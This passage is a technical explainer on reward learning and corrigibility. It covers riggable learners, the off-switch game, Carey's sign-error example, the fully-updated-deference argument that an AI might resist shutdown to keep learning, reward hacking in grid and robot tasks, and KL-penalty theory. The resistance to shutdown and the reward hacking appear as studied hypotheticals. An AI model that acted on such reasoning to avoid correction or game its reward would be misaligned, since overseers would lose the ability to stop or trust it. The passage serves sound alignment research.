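Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple learners on a small grid. Money one square north of the start is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move subtracts 0.1, with no further deduction for reaching the right object. A learner that asks neither parent continues to assign each reward a 50% probability.

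They compared this learner with one whose reward was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her. They treated her answer as correct, which gives these expected rewards:

| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner's behaviour | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Other learner's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
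| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, not known which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner wastes four moves to hear an answer it could already predict, because only asking makes the banker reward certain. Going straight to the money would have been better under both rewards. An extreme version of the original example adds a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy give up reward that it could certainly have had under all of them.

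In the second row, the learner refuses to learn. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", which would limit its reward to 1. If it doesn't ask, half of the banker reward still counts, so taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The learner avoids the question because it predicts the answer correctly, unlike in ordinary lock-in, where a learner avoids an option because it underrates it.

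#### Asking what would have happened

The remedy from the grid example works for any learning process. The developer picks a default policy, such as walking to the mother, and defines the correct reward as the one the learner would have learned under that policy. The learner can still act differently, but its actions no longer change which reward counts as correct.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that must maximise the reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The program can write that reward itself. But if it must instead maximise the reward somebody *would* have written had it never been switched on, writing its own message gives it no information about the right answer.

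This protection has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want to rule out rigging must settle a lot in advance. If the mother's advice is bad, the learner on the grid will follow it anyway, whatever the father says.

### Deferring because the reward is uncertain

Another approach gives the learner a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Its objective is to maximise the person's reward, but it is uncertain what that reward is. If the person is reasonably rational, the robot can learn about the reward from their decision, so waiting can be worth more than acting alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the reward for switching off at zero and describes the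 robot's uncertainty as a probability distribution over the plan's reward.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away the old papers on a desk. This is worth 10 if the owner wants them gone and −10 if she wants to keep them. If the robot waits, she gives the right order 90% of the time. Let *p* be the robot's probability that she wants the papers gone. The expected rewards are

$$\text{act: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

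$$\text{wait: } 0.9 \times 10p - 0.1 \times 10(1-p) = 10p - 1$$

At *p* = 0.5, acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 4. Now suppose the robot sometimes sees her throw away a similar paper, which it considers twice as likely if she wants the desk cleared. Each sighting doubles the odds:

| Sightings | *p* | Act | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
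| 3 | 0.89 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

After four sightings, the robot stops waiting for her decision and would ignore an order to stop. She is nine times as likely to give that order if she wants to keep the papers, so it would lower the robot's odds that she wants them gone from 16:1 to 16:9, which is still a 64% chance. If the robot's assumptions are right, ignoring her is the better choice on average, because she sometimes gives the wrong order.

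If she never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting. But the advantage of waiting would be 10(1 − *p*), which falls from 5 at the start to 0.6 after four sightings and 0.01 after ten. By then, even a slight penalty for waiting would lead the robot to act instead.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this decline in a robot that learns from its orders. At each step, the robot receives an order, estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far, and takes the action that looks best under that estimate. The researchers proved that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its average belief about what the person wants, does at least as well as one that follows every order. Such a robot follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot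 became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders to take the best action.

More observation doesn't always remove the uncertainty. Suppose making tea is the only good action if a person wants tea, but making tea and making coffee are equally good if they just want a hot drink. If people choose at random between equally good actions, a robot that starts at even odds and sees the person make tea should raise its probability that they specifically want tea to 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that in such cases a single observation leaves the robot short of certainty however rational the person is. Such ambiguous evidence can leave the robot some reason to ask, but it also slows recovery from a wrong initial belief. A robot that started at 5% would rise only to about 10% after seeing the person make tea.

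### A wrong model of the person

The calculation about the desk assumes that the owner wants either to throw the papers away or to keep them. Suppose she wants to throw away the advertisements and keep the letters. The robot sees her throw away 20 advertisements, counts each as evidence that she wants everything gone, and reaches odds of about a million to one. She would have to tell it to stop seven times before those odds fell below even. More evidence of the same kind would make the robot harder to stop, because the right answer isn't among the possibilities it considers.

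Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this type can follow an order only if some reward it considers possible would make that order the best choice. For example, a robot might assume that people always want a room either as warm or as cool as possible. If someone orders a medium setting, the robot will choose one of the extremes instead, because no reward it considers possible makes a medium setting best.

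In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually performed as well as possible. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also proposed a check for missing features. The robot follows the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether the reward it would infer from that order alone makes the order the best choice. If it often doesn't, the robot's model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps following orders from then on. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

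Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the check can miss other errors. Suppose a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good one, the robot's prediction looks correct, so the robot passes the check and then carries out the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would always ignore the order to shut down.

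#### A sign error that no order can correct

Carey uses a small game to show why uncertainty may give a robot no reason to obey. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its value is either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54, both of which exceed 1.

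The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ. An order only gives it information about θ, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases the fault coincides with θ = 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game. This is more than the person can gain, because no game is worth more than 2.

Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the robot is instead hard-wired to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

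The hard-wired robot may still avoid places where it can receive the shutdown order. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button has a small disadvantage, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. Carey suggests combining a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify with a learner that has no incentive to disable it. Programmers would then have to get far less right than if shutdown depended on the robot's whole model of human preferences, though Carey leaves open how to build such a system.

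### Fully updated deference

A sufficiently capable robot may resist shutdown even before it has learned much, if it foresees that it will learn more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument about an AI system with three equally likely candidate reward functions. The system begins to act on one of them and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It infers that that reward function is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each.

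Uncertainty about its objective is meant to make a system defer to its programmers. Suppose the system has two candidate objectives and doesn't know which is correct. A compromise between them would score 40 under either. If the system shuts down, the programmers will pursue the correct objective and score 60. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even though the system could score 100 if it knew which objective was correct.

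But the system can instead avoid the shutdown, keep observing people until it knows which candidate is correct, and then achieve 100. The programmers' knowledge, which was the reason to defer to them, is also a reason to study them. Resisting beats deferring as long as the system loses less than 40 points by resisting and learning.

According to Arbital, making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't solve this. If the system can't learn the correct reward from what people do, it has no basis for predicting that they will pursue that reward after it shuts down. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because the system maximises the average of the remaining candidate rewards as though that average were a fixed reward.

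Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that the system may be right to resist. If the true reward is among its candidates and it interprets the evidence correctly, people will get 100 instead of 60. On this view, any harm comes from a wrong set of candidates or a wrong assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, which would be a problem for many other designs too.

This reply is correct but incomplete, since people want a shutdown button largely because they can't be sure that the candidates are right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and might accept correction on that, but nothing people tell it about colours will make it change its goal of making paperclips.

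A more modest defence is that the limit may be far away. While a system still has much to learn about what people want, its uncertainty could make it easier to correct, which might give researchers time to find something better. The desk example supports this only while the missing possibilities don't matter much. How long that would last is an empirical question that can't be answered from these models.

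### Judging each change by current estimates

The opposite design makes a learner suspicious of changes to its reward. Before learning from a new experience, it predicts how the experience would change its behaviour and judges the result by its current estimates. A learner that currently rewards stacking blocks, for instance, would refuse to learn from a faulty sensor if doing so would make it stop stacking them. (Some evidence suggests that language models, too, sometimes act to keep their earlier goals.)

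Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned this idea into a training method. The learner keeps a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a second network, which estimates total future reward. When it takes an action and observes the result, the method proceeds as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, store the experience and continue training.
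2. Otherwise, make two copies of the learner. Train one on the stored experiences alone and the other on those plus the new one, for the same number of updates.
3. Run both resulting policies from the same starting points.
4. Score both with the current reward model and the current estimate of future reward, without updating either.
5. Store the new experience if including it doesn't lower the score. If it does, discard the experience and restart the task.

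The learner first trains on data without reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns more observed reward but does worse at the intended task. For the four grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues removed the means of hacking during this stage. For the three simulated robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the fault.

| Task | Intended aim | Fault that the learner could exploit |
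|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A square at the bottom pays 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without using a forbidden square | The square carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area | A switch makes rocks pay 10 |
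| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Staying in one small region pays a bonus of 50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk | Hard impacts at speed trigger a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run | Running with its front very low triggers a bonus |

Ordinary learners exploited the faults. Across ten random seeds per task, the new method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward and kept improving after the initial stage. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

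The copies need enough training to show how learning from an experience would change the policy. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the check was unreliable because behaviour changed only after the estimates had come to favour the hack, and by then the check accepted it. Giving rejected experiences a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. The penalties stopped the copies from learning the hack, so the method could no longer detect it.

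A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial stage, trained on its predictions and accepted every experience. This matched the learner given the true reward on five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, performance collapsed in most runs because the frozen reward model was wrong. The simpler method also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison isn't fair, since the full method needed a separate model of the tomatoes' true state that the bucket didn't affect. On most of these tasks, therefore, much of the success came from good early data.

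#### Protecting a mistake

The method depends on what the learner already rewards. In Box Moving, a learner using the method with no initial training hacked the reward just as an ordinary learner did. With 100 steps of initial training some runs avoided the hack, and with 300 all of them did, even though most hadn't yet found the best policy for the safe version. The early estimates only had to be accurate enough to rank the hack below the intended behaviour.

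Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on this accuracy. If the learner's score for a policy is never wrong by more than ε, the method rejects any experience that would lower the policy's true reward by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee therefore covers every change larger than 2 points when ε is 1, but only changes larger than 100 points when ε is 50, which leaves out most changes that matter.

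They acknowledge that poor initial estimates "can entrench bad preferences". The earlier reward model shows how this could happen. It scored medium answers correctly at 6, but short ones at 4 instead of 7. Suppose the language model writes a short answer, and an honest judge gives it 7. This differs from the prediction, so the method makes two copies of the language model. The copy trained on the new judgement switches to short answers, while the other continues with medium ones. The current reward model scores the short answers at 4 and the medium ones at 6, so the learner discards the judgement.

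Now suppose short answers deserve only 1, and a broken scoring program gave this one 7. The calculation is the same, but now discarding the score is right. Nothing in the current estimates distinguishes an honest correction from a hack. The guarantee still holds in the honest case, because it covers only improvements of more than 6 points and the estimate for short answers is wrong by 3.

This is worse in one respect than ordinary greedy choice, where a forced trial can correct the mistake. Here the learner has already tried the better option and received the right score, but it discards the score. Forcing it to write more short answers wouldn't help unless it also had to learn from the results.

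The opposite mistake can also survive. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a learner can earn more by repeatedly collecting boosts than by finishing the course. Opryshko and colleagues point out that if the reward model has already learned to reward the boosts, the method would accept experiences that lead to more of this behaviour. They say the method can add to better reward design but can't replace it.

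### Suspecting that the reward is wrong

A learner could instead treat a surprising result as a reason to doubt its current reward. Stuart Armstrong built a small video game to demonstrate this. People enter from the left, and the player saves them by drilling through obstacles so they can leave on the right. The player can also make someone explode, which removes obstacles but kills that person and anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows whenever somebody escapes.

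The program learned a reward model from recordings of good play. Because the bar always grew when someone escaped, the reward model mostly learned to detect the bar. An explosion brought up a large yellow frowning face that covered the bar, and the reward model scored this even higher, so a policy trained on that reward blew everybody up.

The program tried to detect the mistake by comparing the highest-scoring moments in its own play with those in the recordings. A classifier could tell them apart almost immediately. This didn't prove the reward was wrong, since the program might have found a better way to play. The program therefore trained a second reward model on the recordings, adding its suspicious high-scoring moments as examples of low reward. The policy trained on this second reward drilled constantly and saved almost everyone, and its best moments looked much like those in the recordings.

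The program could then switch to the second reward, or cautiously maximise the lower of the two. Both choices saved people in almost every case. An evenly weighted mix of the rewards gave unstable results, because one favoured explosions and the other rescues.

This correction also relies on early data. If the recordings had shown poor play and the program had found a much better strategy, the same procedure would have marked its best moments as low reward because they looked unfamiliar. Armstrong notes that the program could ask a person at this point, which would help separate a clever strategy from a hack.

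Someone who reran the code found that the second reward model had stopped rewarding explosions but hadn't learned what a rescue was. It still gave an average score of 0.60 to a growing bar when nobody escaped, compared with 0.58 before the correction, and almost nothing to a rescue in which the bar stayed still. The program's own play could never produce a rescue with a still bar, because the bar always grew when somebody escaped. Adding as few as 40 edited images of such rescues made the reward model begin to recognise rescues and rely less on the bar.

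## Optimism, pessimism and staying close to the starting model

When the program in Armstrong's drilling game was uncertain which of two rewards was right, it could play safe by maximising the lower one. A learner can apply the same caution to every score from a reward model by subtracting a margin for uncertainty, as the pessimistic customers did earlier, while an optimistic learner adds the margin.

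Suppose a reward model scores three kinds of answer out of 10, and the margin is 4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of judgements of that kind of answer. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

| Answer | Judgements | Estimate | Margin | Estimate minus margin | Estimate plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | **7.8** |
| Medium | 100 | 6.0 | 0.4 | **5.6** | 6.4 |
| Long-winded | 9 | **6.2** | 1.3 | 4.9 | 7.5 |

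From the same data, greedy choice picks long-winded answers, pessimism picks medium ones and optimism picks short ones. If the true rewards are 7 for short, 6 for medium and 5 for long-winded, as in the earlier example, optimism picks the best answers. But short answers could deserve 4, which is within their margin, and optimism would then pick the worst of the three. How much that matters depends on whether anyone will judge the answers the model then writes.

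### When nobody will correct the mistake

With a frozen proxy, the learner pays for a bad choice every time it repeats it, and trying a little-tested answer teaches it nothing.

The case for pessimism also depends on the optimizer's curse, which means that the highest estimate is usually too high, and on errors being larger where there is less evidence. If the learner's estimates were right on average even after it had picked the highest, greedy choice would earn the most reward on average, and subtracting margins from the estimates would only reduce that reward.

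Suppose one well-tested answer is worth 6, and ten lightly tested answers are worth 5 each. The estimates for those ten have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Greedy choice picks one of the ten 82% of the time, because at least one of their estimates is usually above 6. A pessimistic rule that subtracts 2 from each of those ten estimates makes the same mistake 1.3% of the time.

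Pessimism helps here because a good, well-tested answer is available. If the only well-tested answers were poor, pessimism would tend to lead to one of those. The margin also covers only chance errors. If 10,000 judgements all came from people who overrate long-winded answers, the margin would shrink to 0.04 even though the estimate was wrong by a whole point.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that choosing the option with the highest learned reward can fail however large the fixed set of human comparisons is. In their model, an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner picks the weights that make the judges' choices most probable. They found a case with four options where taking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons *n*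 above one. In the same case, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, with high probability.

More comparisons may not help if they are all about other options. Suppose judges compare answers A and B thousands of times but compare C only once, with A, and C wins. If A is really one point better than C, C still wins 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. After that one result, the best-fitting score for C is as far above A's as the model allows, because a bigger lead always makes the result more probable. Another thousand comparisons of A and B wouldn't change C's lead over A.

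The pessimistic method works as follows:

1. Fit the weights to the comparisons.
2. Find all the other weights that are close enough to the fitted ones to be plausible, given the data.
3. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any plausible weights give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest of these scores.

In the example, some plausible weights put C well below A, so the method avoids C.

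With *d* features, the loss is at most of the order of √(*d*/*n*), multiplied by a factor that is small if the comparisons cover the best policy well, even if they don't cover bad policies. The same bound applies relative to any other policy, so if the comparisons cover the best policy poorly, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

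Comparisons give only the differences between scores, so a single answer's score can look infinitely uncertain even when judges have compared that answer with others many times. The method therefore measures uncertainty relative to a reference point. A good rule of thumb is to use the features that occur most often in the data as that point.

These guarantees only partly apply to neural networks. When the reward isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, the proven bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, and the method may be impossible to run directly. As a practical substitute, Zhu and colleagues suggest the penalty that developers already use to keep a policy near its starting model.

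### When a trial buys information

If developers will retrain the proxy on new judgements, the learner loses only a limited number of points by trying an overrated answer. Suppose the short answers in the table really deserve 4, and each new judgement gives exactly that score. After at most four more short answers, their average has dropped to 4.9 and their optimistic score to 6.3. Medium answers have an optimistic score of 6.4, so the learner stops writing short ones. It has lost at most 4 × 2 = 8 points compared with writing medium answers. If short answers deserve 7 instead, the learner gains one point on every later answer.

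This reasoning assumes that the learner has enough choices left to make up for what it loses by exploring, that judges can recognise a good answer, and that a bad trial does no lasting harm. An optimistic chatbot shouldn't test an unusual drug dose on a patient. A learner also shouldn't be optimistic about a frozen proxy, because the bonus would steer it towards the answers whose reward estimates are most uncertain, and those answers would not then be judged.

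The same measure of uncertainty can guide both the choice of new comparisons and how pessimistic a policy should be. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner that can still request comparisons should choose the pairs whose difference the existing data cover worst. A developer could collect comparisons this way and still use a pessimistic policy for the version people rely on.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

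Developers usually add a KL penalty to the reward instead of calculating margins. They look for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the estimated reward of answer *y*, π₀ is the starting model, and β (a new use of the letter) sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy has an exact formula:

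$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_z \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this formula for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the best choice.

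The earlier example of an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, shows how much depends on β:

| Policy | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| β = 1 | 1.8% | 88.7% | 9.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 11.0% | 89.0% | about 1 in 110 million |
| β = 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.3% | almost 0 |

The excellent answer becomes more likely than the mediocre one only when β is below about 0.049. Above that, even a policy that solves the problem perfectly gives the mediocre answer more often.

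The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a positive number, so an answer that the starting model can produce never drops to zero, and an answer that starts at exactly zero stays there. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer's probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Language models give almost any string of words some probability, so in practice the problem is usually an answer that starts out extremely rare.

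The penalty resembles pessimism because it discourages answers that the starting model seldom gives, and judges will often have seen few of those. But the penalty does not depend on what the judges have seen. It discourages a rare excellent answer as much as a rare one that exploits the reward model, and it does little to discourage an overrated answer that was common from the start.

A large enough error in the proxy also overcomes the penalty. Suppose an answer has a starting probability of one in a million, and the proxy mistakenly scores it 10 points above every other answer. The best penalised policy gives that answer 2.2% of the time with β = 1, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.5.

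### Why greedy sampling can work

Wu and colleagues proved that under this penalty a learner can do well without optimism or pessimism. Their learner repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes one answer to a prompt, and the starting model writes another.
2. A judge picks the better answer.
3. The learner refits its reward estimate to all the comparisons so far.
4. It switches to the best penalised policy for the new estimate.

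They call this *greedy sampling* because the learner uses its estimate without adding or subtracting a margin. It still draws its answers at random, so it isn't greedy in the sense of always taking the top-scoring option.

After *T* rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, its total regret is at most of the order of

$$e^{1/\beta}\, d \,\log(NT/\delta)$$

where *N* is the number of reward functions the learner considers possible and *d* measures how complicated that set is. Regret here is the shortfall from the best penalised policy, with the penalty counted as part of the score.

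The proof depends on the limit on how far probabilities can move. Because of this limit, the policy never abandons any of the starting model's answers, so it keeps receiving comparisons for all of them. The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors. A tiny error can reverse an ordinary greedy learner's ranking of two options and switch its choice completely. Under the penalty, the same error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the loss is at most proportional to the square of the error. Errors typically shrink like 1/√*t* after *t* comparisons, so the loss per round shrinks like 1/*t*, and the total over *T* rounds grows only like log *T*.

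The theorem assumes that the true reward is among finitely many candidates, although Wu and colleagues say that standard methods extend the result to infinite sets. It also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that each prompt needs only one answer, and that the learner can calculate the best penalised policy exactly. Real training only approximates that policy and may stall. A related theorem applies to learning from a fixed set of comparisons that covers the starting model's answers well. The learner then needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of the best penalised policy.

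Other researchers had achieved these rates under the Bradley–Terry formula, using optimism for new comparisons and pessimism for fixed ones. Greedy sampling matches them with much less computation. Wu and colleagues also proved the same rates for a more general model, which uses the probability that judges prefer one answer to another and doesn't require answers to have scores. Earlier methods for that model needed a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

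In a small simulation with six possible answers, greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than two optimistic versions but improved at a similar rate. The simulation used β = 1, so if rewards lay between 0 and 1, as in the theory, no answer could become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. In that case, the simulation doesn't test what happens when the policy can move far from the starting model.

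#### Why this doesn't contradict the failure theorems

The learners in the failure theorems stop trying an option once its estimate is too low, whereas a penalised learner only tries it less often. Take the original two slot machines after the usual bad luck, when the better one's average is 0 and the worse one's has settled near 0.1. If the starting policy is a coin toss, the penalised policy plays the better machine with probability

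$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.1/\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1 this is 27%, so the learner soon discovers its mistake. With β = 0.01 it is one in 22,000, so the learner stalls for a long time. With β = 0.001 the learner would effectively never try the better machine. As β approaches zero, the penalised learner becomes the ordinary greedy one, and the *e*<sup>1/β</sup> in the regret bound grows without limit.

The theorems also measure success differently. The failure theorems compare the learner with one that always takes the best option, while Wu and colleagues compare it with the best penalised policy. For β = 1 in the table, that policy gives the mediocre answer 89% of the time, so a learner that does the same has no regret by their measure.

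Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, removes this second difference by asking how soon the fitted reward ranks the right answer first. The learner still collects comparisons with its random, penalised policy, but the loss in each round is the reward given up by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward. Kang proves that the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. With a fixed set of comparisons drawn from the starting model, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore takes roughly twice as many comparisons, whereas a 1/ε rate would require a hundred times as many.

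This result needs the stronger assumption that, under every reward the learner considers possible, the best answer leads all others by at least a fixed margin. Two nearly equal answers would violate this assumption, though confusing them would lose little reward. "Best" means best among the answers that the starting model can give. The theorem guarantees only a finite limit on the total, so the wait could still be very long.

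### Weak penalties and rare good answers

Suppose a good answer is worth 1, the usual answer is worth 0.5, and the starting model gives the good one once in a million times. With β = 1, the best penalised policy gives the good answer only about 1.6 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing on the penalised objective. With β = 0.01, the best penalised policy gives it practically every time, but the learner has to see it first. If its probability doesn't change, a learner that samples two answers per round needs about 350,000 rounds to have a 50% chance of seeing it.

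Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this kind of delay can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. They studied online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy on comparisons of its own answers without a separate reward model. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with just two answers, and a starting model, for which every policy the method produces stays at least 1/8 short of the best penalised score for

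$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with at least some fixed probability. That is only 6 rounds when β = 0.05, but about 134,000 when β = 0.01 and 36 billion when β = 0.005.

The two results are consistent. Wu and colleagues' bound contains a factor of *e*<sup>100</sup> when β = 0.01, so it gives no useful guarantee there. They leave open whether their method needs such a factor. Xie and colleagues' theorem shows that a closely related method can be delayed exponentially. Always taking one answer from the starting model wouldn't help much if that model hardly ever gives the good answer.

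Penalties in practice can be far weaker than this. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments on repeated RLHF, a KL divergence of 200 incurred a penalty of 0.02, which corresponds to β = 0.0001. With a penalty this weak, the limit on how far probabilities can move offers no practical protection against over-optimisation or against neglecting a good answer.

For weak penalties, Xie and colleagues propose adding optimism to online DPO with one extra term in the training objective. In each round, their method, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with one from the starting model. The extra term makes the policy less likely to give the answers that the starting model wrote in earlier rounds. Since probabilities sum to 1, this leaves more probability for answers that the starting model seldom gives. The comparisons still train the policy away from any answers that judges have rejected.

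XPO provably approaches the best penalised policy without the exponential delay, even if the starting model rarely gives good answers, provided the problem isn't inherently too hard to explore. In a preliminary experiment, it matched versions of DPO without this kind of optimism while using significantly fewer comparisons. XPO needs new judgements every round, so it can't help with a frozen proxy.

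### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

Stopping optimisation early can also limit the damage from a frozen proxy. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop by treating the true reward and the proxy as directions in space. If the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies the same way, and a larger angle means more disagreement. The developer has to supply an upper limit θ on this angle.

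At each step of training, the rule divides the gain in proxy reward by the size of the change in behaviour. It stops training when this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. With θ = 30°, training stops when a step increases the proxy reward by less than half as much as a step of the same size along the proxy's direction would. Such a step is more than 60° from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be 30° from the proxy's on the other side, which would put it more than 90° from the step, so the step would reduce the true reward.

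Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same kinds of small environments where they had measured over-optimisation. With the rule, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as a step could reduce any true reward within the angle, even if that step would increase most of them. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

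The protection depends on how θ is set. Setting it too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low can allow as much harm as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues built both rewards themselves, whereas a developer would have to estimate the angle between them, perhaps from the amount of training data or a few expensive expert judgements. They also suggest treating the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward, so that the proxy is retrained instead of staying fixed.

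### Penalising suspiciously good words

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes a change to the training algorithm. The method assumes that in ordinary writing no single word should raise the reward enormously, so a word that does is probably exploiting a fault in the reward model. At each point in an answer, it compares the advantage of the model's most likely, or "greedy", token with that of a randomly sampled token. Training makes the greedy token less likely if its advantage is far higher, and more likely, as usual, if its advantage is only slightly higher.

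The author tested this on GPT2-small, an early and very small language model, with a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Scores normally ran from −0.5 to 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" scored 1. The author trained 50 models with each method and prompted them all with the same opening words about existential philosophers. The word appeared in 85% of outputs after ordinary RLHF and 26% after the modified training. When the author removed the bonus from the reward model, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

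The new method exploited the fault less and left quality about the same as measured by this reward model, though the author points out that a human judge would probably have marked down the repetition. Training took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. Towards the end, the models trained with the new method began to score above 0.5, which is possible only with the bonus word, so longer training might have shown that the method only delays the exploit.

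The author calls the experiment a proof of concept, and the fault in it was unusually easy to target because it involved a single word. A reward model that overrates a confident tone would spread its error over many words, each with only a slightly raised advantage. The method's assumption also fails when a single token does decide whether an answer is good. In a mathematics problem, the final number can account for the entire reward, and the method might then penalise the model for getting that number right.

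## Whether early goals persist inside a trained network

A penalty for leaving the starting model deliberately preserves some of what that model does. Some alignment researchers worry that training also preserves things nobody meant to keep. A neural network might form a crude goal early on, when it can respond only to simple features of its surroundings, and still pursue that goal once it is capable of pursuing what its developers intended. Nobody has proved that this happens. The argument for it has four steps:

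1. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the network in whichever direction improves its score fastest at that moment.
2. Simple features that go along with reward are quicker to learn than the intended goal, so the network comes to act on them first.
3. Once acting on them earns most of the reward, learning the intended goal would bring little further improvement, and later training mostly builds on what is already there.
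4. The network may therefore keep pursuing the simple features after it has become able to pursue the intended goal.

### Following the steepest improvement

Training scores a network's outputs with a *loss*, a number that is lower when the outputs are better. If θ stands for all the network's parameters, *L* for the loss and η for the step size, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

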